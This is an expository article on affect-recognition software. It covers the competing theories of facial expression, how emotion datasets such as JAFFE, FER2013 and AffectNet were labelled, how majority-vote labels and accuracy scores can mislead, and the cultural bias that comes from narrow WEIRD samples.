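# Cultural bias in the emotion categories used by affect-recognition systems, and the moral weight of emotion labels

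## Emotion categories and the systems that assign them

Affect recognition software, also called emotion recognition software, assigns an emotional state to a person from their face, voice, body or written words. In a widely retold demonstration in December 2005, Nicu Sebe, a computer vision researcher at the University of Amsterdam, ran a reproduction of the *Mona Lisa* through a program he had developed with colleagues in Illinois. The program scored the sitter as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful, 2% angry, less than 1% neutral and not at all surprised, according to The Seattle Times' *"Mona Lisa" smile is no mystery, scientists discover* (2005).

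The researchers meant this as fun and knew the result would be unscientific. The program needed a neutral picture of the same person for comparison. None exists of Leonardo's sitter, so Sebe blended the faces of ten women of Mediterranean ancestry as a substitute. He also tried other famous images. The Christian Science Monitor's *What if your laptop knew how you felt?* reports that the program rated Che Guevara as mostly sad and the figure in Munch's *The Scream* as more surprised than frightened.

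It is unclear what the percentages measure. Sebe took them for a mixture. He told Connor (2005), in *The sulk behind the smile of the 'Mona Lisa'*, that people show "a blend of different emotions", which would mean that the sitter felt a little real disgust on the day. But the same four numbers could be the probabilities the program assigns to each label being correct, with 83% on "happy" and the remaining 17 points spread over the other words. They could also measure how closely the curve of her lips resembles the lips in photographs that someone labelled "happy". Or they could predict that 83 of 100 viewers would pick "happy" if they had to pick one emotion. These readings can easily differ, since a bored woman holding a polite smile for a painter might resemble the "happy" photographs and be called happy by most viewers while feeling no happiness.

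An emotion taxonomy is the fixed list of categories from which a system, or a person labelling pictures for it, must choose. Sebe's had six emotions: happiness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. The program could only divide its scores among these. Sebe suggested to Connor that the 9% score for disgust might explain why some viewers sense irony in the portrait. Irony was not on the list, so the program could only have counted any irony in the face as one or more of the six emotions.

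Commercial systems still follow much the same plan. Typically the program finds a face in an image, measures its features, compares them with patterns learned from pictures labelled by people, and returns a score for one or more words on its list. Programs for voice and text do something similar with pitch or vocabulary. Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, returns the name of an emotion and a confidence between 0 and 100. *Emotion*, a page of Amazon Web Services' technical documentation, lists the names as happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm and fear, with "unknown" as a fallback. These include all six of Sebe's categories from two decades earlier.

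Amazon warns customers that the output is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state", since someone who makes a sad face may only be pretending. That warning is a little at odds with the label customers receive, which is simply SAD, with nothing to indicate that it means "looks sad to most people". In 2018, Microsoft made a bolder claim on its website, describing a similar list of emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces, reproduces the passage.

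Early hopes for the technology included teaching, security and help for people with autism, and market researchers read faces to gauge what consumers think of a product, as Research Live's *The limit of reading facial movements* describes. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing set its office doors to open when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026).

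### Four accounts of what a face does

What "83% happy" could mean depends on what a smile is, and psychologists do not agree about that.

Sebe's six words come from basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish. The theory holds that evolution gave humans a small set of emotions, each a ready-made response to a recurring problem such as a rival's threat or a child's cry. Each emotion has its own triggers, bodily changes and facial expression. For anger, Ekman described lowered and drawn-together brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. If the theory is right, angry people should tend to make that face, and people who make it should tend to be angry. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a critic of the theory, says in Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* that scowls should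 then go with "anger and only anger".

Many faces fail to match, which Ekman explained by display rules, the norms people learn as they grow up about when, how and to whom they may show a feeling. Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* accordingly calls expressions "both universal and culture-specific". Experiments also support the theory. Since Ekman's photograph studies of the late 1960s, people in many countries have matched posed faces to the expected words more often than chance would allow, and *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* reports over a hundred replications. The theory is also intuitive, but Russell (2015), in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, counts that against it because he regards the theory as an elaboration of a folk belief at least as old as Aristotle.

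Defenders of basic emotion theory have since revised it. In *Debate: Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell* (2015), two of them, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, accepted that the correlation between the predicted muscle movements and what people report feeling tends to lie between .25 and .40. The movements therefore account for roughly 6% to 16% of the variation in reported feeling. Keltner and Cordaro now look for emotion in voice, gaze, posture and touch as well. They think gratitude, for example, can be recognised from touch but has no distinct facial expression. They would also drop the word "basic", and the updated theory in *Emotional Expression* (2019) has more than 20 emotions. A program that assigns one of six emotion words to a single still photograph follows the older version of the theory.

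Appraisal theory holds that feelings arise from how a person evaluates an event, including whether it is sudden, whether it is pleasant, whether it gets in their way and whether they can do anything about it. In the version that Klaus Scherer developed at the University of Geneva, people make these evaluations in a fixed order, and each one moves the face before the next occurs. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) applies this account to fear using action units, the single visible movements that the Facial Action Coding System catalogues. A sudden event should raise the brows and draw them together, lift the upper lids and drop the jaw. Judging that the event blocks a goal should lower the brows and tighten the lids and lips. Judging that one is powerless should stretch the lips sideways and pull their corners down. These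 movements accumulate into what an observer calls a fearful face.

It follows that no facial movement is unique to fear. A lowered brow should appear whenever something blocks a goal, which can happen in anger, in fear or with an everyday obstacle such as a jammed printer. The order of movements should matter too, and a photograph doesn't record it. Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2015), in *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task*, tested the timing with electrodes over the brow, cheek and forehead of people who were gambling. News of a win, a loss or a draw changed muscle activity starting at about 600 milliseconds. Manipulating the player's sense of power changed it starting at about 800, in the order that the model predicts, while results for a separate check on control were inconclusive. Electrodes pick up activity too faint to see, so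 the experiment is better evidence about how faces work than about what a camera could detect.

Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain makes an emotion in the moment by using learned concepts to give meaning to sensations from the body and the surroundings. People learn these concepts partly from their own past and partly from other people, and *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* adds that the relevant concepts are those of the person's culture. On this view, "anger" names a category whose members need not look alike. Barrett and colleagues argue that when the purpose of anger is to get past an obstacle, a scowl may help in one situation and a smile or a laugh in another. Barrett treats this variation as part of the expression, whereas basic emotion theorists think it arises when display rules or self-control interfere with the true expression. Under her theory,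 an observer also needs learned concepts to see anger in a face. A facial pattern that reliably occurred with one emotion and no other, across all people and places, would count against the theory.

The behavioural ecology view, which Alan Fridlund of the University of California, Santa Barbara, developed in the 1990s, explains facial expressions without appealing to emotion. Fridlund drew on zoologists who had stopped treating animal displays as outbursts of an inner state, because an animal that kept signalling to its own disadvantage would not survive long. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) describes human facial expressions as tools for influencing whoever is watching. A smile invites the other person to play or be friendly, a scowl presses them to back down, and a pout asks for help or reassurance. The person making the face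 may or may not feel a matching emotion. Expressions should therefore change with the audience and with what the person wants from it. People also make faces when alone, and Patterson and colleagues answer that they are then addressing an imagined listener, God, or a computer that has crashed. That is plausible, but it makes the view harder to refute, because one can propose an audience of this kind for almost any solitary expression.

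Keltner and Cordaro grant that facial displays signal intentions, but say that intention and feeling usually occur together, so a face can convey both. Fridlund replied in the same debate that he knows of no scientific method for confirming that happiness is present or absent. Anyone who wants to measure how often a program correctly identifies happiness would need such a method.

### Feeling, showing and reading

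Arguments over whether emotions are "universal" tend to combine three claims: that people everywhere feel similar emotions, that they show them in the same way, and that observers can correctly identify those emotions from the face. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, states the universality hypothesis as the view that basic emotions are "expressed and recognized similarly across cultures", which combines the second and third claims.

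People can feel an emotion without showing it in the expected way. Patterson and colleagues recount an experiment in which participants walked down a bare corridor to a laboratory and did some tasks. The experimenters then moved the corridor walls, so that participants left by the same door into a small bright green room with a red office chair. Almost all of them reported feeling quite surprised and showing it, but only 5% had made the face that basic emotion theory assigns to surprise. A defender of the theory could answer that an odd room is only a mild shock, and Keltner and Cordaro make a similar point about fear and anger, which laboratories seldom provoke in earnest. Still, the participants were surprised enough to believe that their faces had shown it.

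Observers can also agree with one another and be largely wrong about the person. Scherer and colleagues describe a study at a major airport in which 110 passengers who had just reported lost luggage rated their own emotional state. The agents who had served them also rated it, as did judges who watched video of 40 of the passengers. Smiles of a type that Ekman had classed as "felt" were associated with high ratings for good humour from both agents and judges, but only weakly with the passengers' own ratings. A program trained on the judges' ratings would have learned the judges' impressions, and it would have done well on a test scored by those same judges.

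People can even read an expression successfully, in a sense, when there is no feeling behind it. Patterson and colleagues imagine a teaching program whose cartoon tutor smiles when a child answers correctly. The child understands the smile, and nobody concludes that the computer is happy.

Inferring anger from a scowl depends on how often scowling people are angry, which is different from how often angry people scowl. In an invented example, a man is angry for 50 of every 1,000 minutes. He scowls for half of those minutes, and for a tenth of the other 950 because he is concentrating, confused or facing the sun. That makes 25 minutes of scowling when he is angry and 95 when he is not. He is five times as likely to scowl when angry, but about four-fifths of his scowling happens when he isn't. Barrett and colleagues use two terms for what a diagnostic expression would need: reliability, meaning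 that the emotion regularly produces the face, and specificity, meaning that other things do not. The man's scowl is fairly reliable but not specific enough to infer anger from.

The parties agree that people everywhere can infer something about others from their faces, which Russell calls "minimal universality" in *Facial expressions of emotion*. They disagree about how much more than that is true, and of which people. Psychology has drawn most of its participants from populations that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Critics of the classic face studies, including Patterson and colleagues, object that those studies based a claim about all of humanity on very few cultures.

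### The story inside a label

Mistaking concentration for anger matters partly because "angry", unlike "brow lowered", is not a neutral description. People understand specific emotions in terms of scripts, an idea that Boston College's *James Russell* lists among Russell's contributions. The usual script for anger includes a wrong, someone who committed it, and an urge to hit back. Sadness needs a loss and perhaps no culprit. A label can therefore carry a moral narrative, an implied story that assigns cause, blame, innocence or character, and this story tends to be attached to whoever is given the label.

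Barrett and colleagues report that judges and jurors routinely use faces to decide whether a defendant is guilty or remorseful, and cite research in which defendants who seemed untrustworthy received harsher sentences. A person is more likely to give that impression if the structure of their face resembles a scowl, even at rest. A defendant who lowers his brows while the victim's sister gives evidence may be straining to hear her. He seems sorry if he is labeled sad, but the label "angry" suggests that he resents being there and might offend again. "Calm", which is on Amazon's list and looks like the most harmless label there, could be the worst for him, because it suggests that he can listen to her and not care.

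## How emotion words become training labels

### Six words and the photographs that fitted them

The six words in Sebe's program largely go back to an experiment that Paul Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Wallace Friesen published in *Science* in 1969. They started with about 3,000 posed photographs of faces and searched for those that showed "only the pure display of a single affect". They kept thirty, although *Labels and Emotions* (Campolo, 2026), a history of how emotion research and machine learning came together, says they kept thirty for each emotion. On either count, they rejected at least 94% of the photographs. The people in the remaining photographs were all white and included children, actors and psychiatric patients.

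Ekman's team showed the pictures to people in the United States, Brazil, Japan, New Guinea and Borneo. For each face, viewers had to pick happiness, surprise, fear, anger, sadness or "disgust-contempt", in translation. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the results. In the first three countries, the intended word was always the most common choice, with 63% to 97% of the answers. Agreement was lower in New Guinea and Borneo, where 40% to 54% chose "fear" for the fearful faces, and in one New Guinea group 56% called the sad faces angry. The team blamed language barriers and an unfamiliar task. Critics have since objected to making people choose from a list, although Ekman (1993) points out that Carroll Izard found similar agreement on most emotions when he let people use their own words.

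The experimenters decided in advance which word was correct for each face. If the New Guinea group had chosen the labels instead, the photographs labeled sad would have been labeled angry.

Some datasets include contempt as a seventh emotion because Ekman and Friesen later reported, in *A New Pan-Cultural Facial Expression of Emotion* (1986), that people in ten places recognised a separate expression for it.

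### From muscles to neural networks

Ekman and Friesen also wanted a way to measure faces that did not depend on a viewer's opinion. In their first attempt, in 1971, they relied heavily on intuition to match movements to emotions, "checking our hypotheses with a mirror and by looking at each other" (quoted in Campolo). By the end of the decade they had developed the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, with its 44 action units. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, for example, and unit 6 raises the cheeks. FACS has no emotion words in it, and Kanade, Cohn and Tian, in *Comprehensive Database for Facial Expression Analysis*, call it "purely descriptive". To label units 6 and 12 "happy", a coder needs a second system, such as EMFACS, that translates combinations of movements into emotions.

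In a 1992 report to the US National Science Foundation on a meeting of emotion researchers and computer scientists, Ekman estimated that one minute of video took an hour to code and that a coder needed about 100 hours of training. The group, which included the neural-network researcher Terrence Sejnowski, hoped to automate the work. Campolo describes the report's example, a network that sorts faces into male and female. A picture of 30 by 30 pixels becomes 900 numbers, which go into the network. Its internal settings are random at first, so its first answers are meaningless. Backpropagation compares each answer with the correct one and adjusts every setting slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over many pictures. The same method could sort faces by action unit or emotion, but the group mainly lacked a large collection of labelled faces.

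Campolo argues that the psychology suited machine learning unusually well. In the 1969 experiment, a person looked at a photograph and chose one word from a short list, and the researcher checked it against the right answer. A supervised classifier, a program that learns to sort things from labelled examples, does almost exactly the same task. Both fields were also already working with pictures of faces. The rival theories would have been much less convenient, because none of them implies that a single photograph is enough to determine which emotion a person has.

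The scientists involved knew the list of emotions was incomplete. In *Automating The Facial Action Coding System*, Bartlett, Donato and colleagues, including Ekman and Sejnowski, noted that faces also show interest, boredom and confusion. They added that one category can contain both annoyance and fury, and suggested that a blend of happiness and disgust looks smug.

### Five collections of faces

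The five later datasets below all use the same six emotions as Sebe's program, sometimes with additions, but they differ a good deal in what their labels record.

| Dataset | Size | Added labels | Source of the faces | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 213 photographs | Neutral | Ten Japanese women, posing | The requested pose, with ratings by 60 observers |
| Extended Cohn-Kanade (CK+) | 593 video sequences, 327 with an emotion label | Contempt | 123 adults, performing facial movements | Rules about action units, then a visual check |
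| FER2013 | 35,887 photographs | Neutral | Google image search | The search term, checked by people |
| AffectNet | About 450,000 hand-labelled photographs | Neutral, contempt | Three search engines | One annotator per photograph |
| RAF-DB | 29,672 photographs | Neutral | Internet searches | The annotators' top choice or top two |

Michael Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba planned and assembled JAFFE, a set of facial-expression pictures, in Japan in 1996. The volunteers who posed read a Japanese emotion word, watched their own reflection and pressed the shutter themselves, without coaching on which muscles to move. Sixty Japanese women then rated every picture from one to five on each of six emotions. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021) reports that the highest-rated word matched the requested pose for 81% of the pictures. For fear, the match was only 25%, and the raters more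 often saw surprise or disgust. They saw some expression in every "expressionless" pose. According to the file that comes with the pictures, the expressions are "never pure expressions of one emotion but always admixtures". However, each picture's filename contains a single code for the requested pose, and that code is much easier to train on than six average ratings.

For the original Cohn-Kanade collection, an experimenter asked 210 adults to perform 23 facial displays. The instructions described muscle movements, and participants did not have to feel any emotion. Trained coders agreed well on the movements, with a kappa of 0.82 at the peak of the display (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The emotion labels were much less reliable. In *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that these labels recorded what the experimenter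 had requested, not what the person had done. They replaced them with rules based on the FACS manual. An angry face had to show both tightened and pressed lips, and a happy one needed raised lip corners. Researchers then watched each clip to check that it looked right. The remaining 266 sequences have no emotion label. A program that does well on CK+ has therefore learned what the manual's writers thought anger looks like, but its score does not show how often angry people look that way.

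The FER2013 dataset came from a machine-learning contest. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how its makers combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity, and searched Google Images for the combinations. People removed pictures that seemed wrong, and the organisers mapped the search words onto seven labels. The dataset had 8,989 faces labelled happy and 547 labelled disgusted. When Goodfellow tested people on the pictures, they chose the dataset's label about 65% of the time. In *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016), another group chose it only 58.2% of the time. Researchers still use the dataset. *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) trains a new model on it but lists mislabelled pictures among the dataset's faults.

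*AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) provides some evidence of how far a search word can be from what people see in a picture. It collected faces by searching with 1,250 phrases in six languages, and twelve trained annotators at the University of Denver then labelled them. Of the pictures found by searching for fear, the annotators labelled 4% as fear and 29% as happy. FER2013's checkers presumably removed many such mismatches, but a search word is a poor starting point for a label.

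The Denver annotators often disagreed as well. Two of them independently labelled 36,000 of the pictures and gave the same answer for 60.7%. They could choose "none" for a face that was, for example, bored, tired, ashamed or focused. When one chose "none", the other agreed only 10% of the time and called the face angry 17% of the time. The remaining pictures each had only one annotator, so nobody knows which of those labels a second person would have changed.

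*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) describes two overlapping sets of pictures in RAF-DB. The basic set, with 15,339 pictures, keeps the label that annotators chose most often for each face. The compound set keeps the top two, so a face can be labeled both happy and surprised, for example. Khan and Stinson used the basic set for their audit because it has one label per face, as AffectNet does.

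### Lists for text

Programs that label emotion in writing have a wider choice of taxonomies. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compares four common ones. Ekman's has the familiar six emotions. The psychologist Robert Plutchik added anticipation and trust to those six. W. Gerrod Parrott arranged emotions in a hierarchy under love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear, and counted disgust as a kind of anger. GoEmotions has 27 emotions, including embarrassment, gratitude and remorse.

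Because these lists differ, the same feeling can be labeled anger in one dataset and sadness in another. Suppose someone writes, "My sister got the job I applied for", and an annotator detects envy. Envy falls under anger in Parrott's hierarchy. GoEmotions doesn't include envy, so the annotator might choose disappointment instead, which Dorn and colleagues group under sadness when they merge the four lists into seven categories.

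Merging emotion labels is often necessary to compare programs, and Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that their seven categories are not adequate to the range of human emotion. Merging can also remove the part of a label that matters morally. Their "sadness" category, for example, includes both grief and remorse. A court would care a great deal whether a defendant's letter expressed remorse for what he did or grief over his own situation, but a program using these categories would label both "sadness".

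### Four votes for anger

Suppose ten annotators label one face, and four choose anger, three sadness and three neutral. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had ten people relabel each picture in FER2013 for *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, so splits like this are a practical problem. The usual solution is majority voting, which makes the most popular answer the ground-truth label, the one the dataset treats as correct. That answer doesn't need more than half the votes, so this face would be labeled "anger".

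A network first gives the face a raw score $z_k$ for each of its $K$ labels. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three labels, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 become the same percentages, because only the differences between scores affect the result. A face that fits every label badly can therefore get as high a top percentage as a face that fits one label well.

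Training then compares the output with a target $p_k$ using the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that the procedure tries to make as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log q_k$$

Under majority voting, the target is 1 for anger and 0 for everything else. The formula shrinks to $-\log q_{\text{anger}}$, and the three votes for sadness no longer appear in it. If the target is the actual split of votes, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the penalties are very different:

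| Network's output (anger, sadness, neutral) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the split of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.11 | 1.84 |
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.01 | 3.18 |

When the target is the majority label, a network that exactly reproduces the annotators' split has the highest loss in the column. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is $q_k - p_k$, which for anger is 0.4 − 1, or −0.6. Training therefore raises the anger score and lowers the other two, and the slopes reach zero only when anger reaches 100%. When the target is the split itself, all three slopes are zero at 40%, 30% and 30%, so training no longer changes the scores.

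If similar faces among the thousands a network trains on have different majority labels, their effects partly cancel out and the network's output stays uncertain. But if ten annotators split 4–3–3 over each of a hundred similar faces, with "anger" always getting the four votes, all hundred are labeled "anger" and train the network toward the same answer. The network may become almost certain that such faces show anger, even though six of the ten annotators chose a different label each time.

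The stored label also makes this face indistinguishable from one that all ten annotators called angry. A program that outputs "sadness" is marked wrong, although three people agreed with it. Anyone who later sees "anger, 97%" can't tell that only four of ten annotators chose anger, or that changing one of those votes to sadness would have changed the label. One possible remedy is to train on the split of votes. Barsoum and colleagues found that this improved accuracy by just over one percentage point, even though they scored it against the majority label.

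Barsoum and colleagues also tested how many annotators it takes to get a stable label. The majority label from three annotators matched that of all ten 46% of the time, and with seven annotators it matched more than 80% of the time. AffectNet's use of one annotator per image looks weak by comparison, although Mollahosseini and colleagues trained their annotators, while Barsoum and colleagues used paid crowd workers.

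Another problem is that the loss is added up over all the pictures, so a network can do well overall while often getting rare emotions wrong. Of the test faces that most people had called disgusted, Barsoum and colleagues' best network called 58% angry and only 26% disgusted. The percentages suggest that there may have been as few as 19 of these faces, so the exact figures are unreliable.

### What an accuracy score measures

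Accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a program's top answer matches the stored label. It measures agreement with the label's source, which may be an annotator, a rulebook or a search engine. The winning program in the FER2013 contest reached 71.2%, compared with about 65% for people. It was better than people at predicting labels that came from a Google search and some filtering, which is not a good reason to conclude that it understood human faces better.

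Lyons objected to a similar comparison in the 1990s. The computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang had trained a network on JAFFE and concluded that it outperformed the human raters. But the network had been trained on the requested poses, while the raters had only said what they saw. The same women could also appear in both the training and test images. When Lyons and colleagues later tested a program on women who were not in its training images, accuracy fell significantly.

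The labels can also limit how high a program can score. When two annotators disagreed about a picture in AffectNet's original test set, Mollahosseini and colleagues used the search word as the label if either annotator had chosen it, which settled 29.5% of the disagreements. For the rest, about 28% of the test pictures, they picked one of the two answers at random. A program can match a random pick between two answers only about half the time, so even a perfect one would score no more than about 86% on average.

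Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. Khan and Stinson audited a model with 89% accuracy on RAF-DB and another with 66% on AffectNet. The first model may be better, but it also had fewer labels to choose from, and its answers were scored against different annotators' labels.

A high score can still seem to show that the labels name something real. Campolo finds that machine-learning researchers tend to treat a program's success at finding a pattern as evidence of an underlying cause. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) tested this reasoning in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* by analysing three datasets in two ways. A supervised program received emotion labels and learned to predict them. An unsupervised program received only the measurements and grouped similar ones. If the emotion words describe the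 main divisions in the data, the groups should roughly match the words.

The first set of data consisted of brain scans of 16 people who had imagined themselves in happy, sad or frightening scenes. None of the data sets came from faces. The supervised program picked the right label 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The unsupervised program found one group in the scans of eight participants, two groups in six and three in two, and the groups mixed all three emotions. The researchers had already confirmed that this method could find known categories in artificial data.

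In the second set, 46 people wore heart monitors in daily life and described their feelings in their own words whenever their heart rate changed without any movement. The third set contained people's reports on 2,185 video clips. The supervised program used ratings of each clip, such as how pleasant or safe it felt, to predict which of nine emotion words fitted it. It was right 47% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Clustering the same ratings produced three groups, one of which combined adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. The supervised program could predict the labels to some extent in all three sets, but the groups produced by clustering did not consistently match the labels in any of them.

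Azari and colleagues leave two explanations open. The categories might be real but faint in these measurements, so that the grouping reflected something stronger but irrelevant, such as what a participant had for breakfast. Or the words might cover very varied events that don't form natural groups, an explanation favoured by the theory of Lisa Feldman Barrett, a co-author. The results are weak evidence against basic emotions, since the first explanation is quite plausible. They are a better reason to doubt that a label names a natural category just because a program can learn it. A program could learn to spot weeds from photographs labelled by gardeners, even though weeds aren't a botanical group and are mostly just plants that gardeners don't want.

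Lyons defends JAFFE by replying that none of this matters if the program's target is perceived emotion, meaning how a face looks to other people. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen exhibited the pictures and published an essay that treated the dataset as a typical example of training sets built on the assumption of a fixed link between a face and a "true emotional state". Lyons answers that JAFFE was not built on that assumption. He and his colleagues created it to compare a mathematical model of vision with what observers saw, and they never claimed that the women felt the emotions they posed. He had made the same case earlier in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020).

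This defence of JAFFE is convincing. Perceived emotion is also a reasonable thing to predict, since an animator may want to know whether a character looks frightened. But JAFFE's ratings record only how sixty Japanese women saw some posed faces in the 1990s. The output of a program trained on them could justify saying that a new face would probably look sad to similar women. The defence doesn't extend to an employer or a court that takes the same output to mean that the person is sad. Lyons himself warned in 2007, when JAFFE had become a popular benchmark, that classifying its expressions was not the same research problem as recognising emotion.

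## Who was studied, who was photographed and who did the labelling

Everything a program learns about emotion comes from particular people. A few psychologists chose the words, volunteers or strangers on the internet supplied the faces, and annotators, such as the Japanese women who rated the faces in JAFFE, matched the two. Who these people were hardly matters if people everywhere show and read emotions alike, but if they don't, the program applies the habits of a small group to everyone.

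### The critique of WEIRD samples

Psychologists were studying a narrow range of people long before anyone sold emotion software. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called these people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and asked how typical of humanity they are. They drew on Jeffrey Arnett's count of participants in leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of these, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the main social psychology journal, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as someone from outside the West.

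Those counts are now old, and journals today may have better samples. But most of the emotion lists in current software are older than the counts, so better sampling since then would not have changed where the words came from.

A narrow sample can mislead if people vary widely and Western students are not typical. Henrich and colleagues examined both questions by comparing results from experiments that researchers had repeated in many societies. One used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, the strongest effect in any of the 16 societies tested. San foragers in the Kalahari did not see the illusion. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers a share of some money and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both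 with nothing. Americans made generous offers and rejected low ones, while people in some of the smallest societies offered little and accepted what they got.

Some other differences are more relevant to emotion annotation. Americans tend to explain people's actions by their character, even when circumstances forced them, whereas East Asians more often point to the circumstances. Americans also look longer at the main object in a picture, and East Asians look more at the background. An annotator labelling the emotion in a cropped image of a face has no background to look at. The task may therefore suit American habits better, although none of these experiments tested annotators.

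Henrich and colleagues concluded that psychologists should stop generalising from WEIRD participants to humanity without evidence. They went further and argued that WEIRD people fall at the extreme end of the range so often that they may be among the worst people to generalise from.

They did, however, list the recognition of basic facial expressions among the *similarities* between industrialised and small-scale societies, and described the evidence from small-scale societies as limited but convincing. In a meta-analysis they cited, what populations had in common accounted for 58% of the variation in recognising emotions, and cultural differences accounted for 9%. They named Ekman as an exception to psychology's usual habits, which is fair, given his team's work in New Guinea and Borneo. They did not review how openly people express emotion, because researchers already expected that to vary.

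Ekman's viewers were fairly diverse, so the acronym alone is a weak argument against him. A better one is that the people in the photographs and the psychologists who chose the emotion words were not diverse.

### Objections and replies

The journal printed 28 commentaries on the article. By the authors' own count, 23 largely supported it and only one firmly disagreed.

Will Bennis and Douglas Medin agreed that psychologists rely too heavily on Western participants, but doubted that Westerners are so unusual. With a thousand populations to choose from, they argued, it would be a remarkable coincidence if psychologists had started with the oddest one. They suspected that the research methods made Westerners look unusual. If researchers study humour by testing jokes on American students and keeping the ones that get a laugh, fewer people will laugh at those jokes abroad, and Americans will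 appear to have an extreme sense of humour. The Müller-Lyer illusion is likewise in the textbooks because it works so well on the students who read them. Bennis and Medin suggested that if Chinese rice farmers had invented psychology, they would now look like the outliers.

Ekman's photographs may have given American viewers a similar advantage, because Americans had selected them. People in New Guinea could do worse with these photographs even if they read each other's faces perfectly. Selection by Americans can't fully explain the results, though, because viewers in Brazil and Japan also usually chose the intended words.

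Other commentators wondered whether people in different societies had understood the tasks the same way. Richard Shweder recalled an expedition to the Torres Strait in the 1890s, where William McDougall touched people's skin with one or two metal points and asked how many they felt. Murray Islanders could apparently tell two points apart at half the distance Englishmen needed. The psychologist Edward Titchener objected in 1916 that the islanders may have answered "two" whenever the touch felt different from a single point, while the Englishmen waited until they felt two distinct points. Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber raised a similar doubt about the Ultimatum Game, because players may have had different ideas about whose money it was.

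Henrich and colleagues replied that eye tracking, memory tests and reaction times all showed the same differences in thinking style, and that one misunderstanding was unlikely to affect them all in the same direction. In a second round of the money games, researchers had checked that players understood the rules and interviewed them afterwards, and the results held up. Henrich and colleagues also noted that the same methods had revealed similarities between populations, so anyone who trusts the methods for those findings has to take the differences seriously too.

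Ekman's team had also blamed misunderstanding for some of its results in New Guinea and Borneo. This reasonably explains low agreement, because confused people tend to scatter their answers. It is a weaker explanation for the New Guinea group that mostly called the sad faces angry. Confusion alone would not make most of a group choose the same "wrong" word, although a bad translation might.

The commentators who firmly disagreed, Lowell Gaertner and colleagues, argued that human universals underlie behaviour. Jains and kosher-keeping Jews eat different things, but they all need food. Similarly, they said, a shared mental process may lead to different behaviour under different customs. Ekman's display rules are an explanation of this kind. Even if it is right, it doesn't help affect recognition much, because a camera records only the behaviour.

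The anthropologist Daniel Fessler credited emotion research with more cross-cultural work than most of psychology, but thought that researchers still overlook things when they study people like themselves. Thousands of papers on shame deal with self-consciousness and moral failure. For many of the world's peoples, according to Fessler, shame also includes what English speakers would call respect or fear towards a person of higher rank. English speakers usually recognise this in their own experience once somebody points it out, but they don't bring it up themselves. If the researcher doesn't think of it either, studying more English speakers won't reveal the omission.

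Henrich and colleagues agreed that psychology needs more researchers and participants from outside the West. They did not think anyone should stop studying their own culture, since a researcher's intuitions about it can be useful.

### Four ways in

A narrow sample can enter an affect-recognition system through the theory that supplies its emotion words, the faces or texts it is built from, the annotators who label them, and the test set.

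Fessler's example shows how cultural bias can enter through the theory. Researchers can only list an emotion if they have thought of it and consider it important. Shame, for instance, is not one of Ekman's original six emotions.

*Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) examined 26 datasets recorded in laboratories and released between 1998 and 2018. It compared the participants with the characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination, including race, sex, age and disability. Together, the datasets contained 1,121 people. Half of them had fewer than 30 people each, and one collection of film clips had two, both men.

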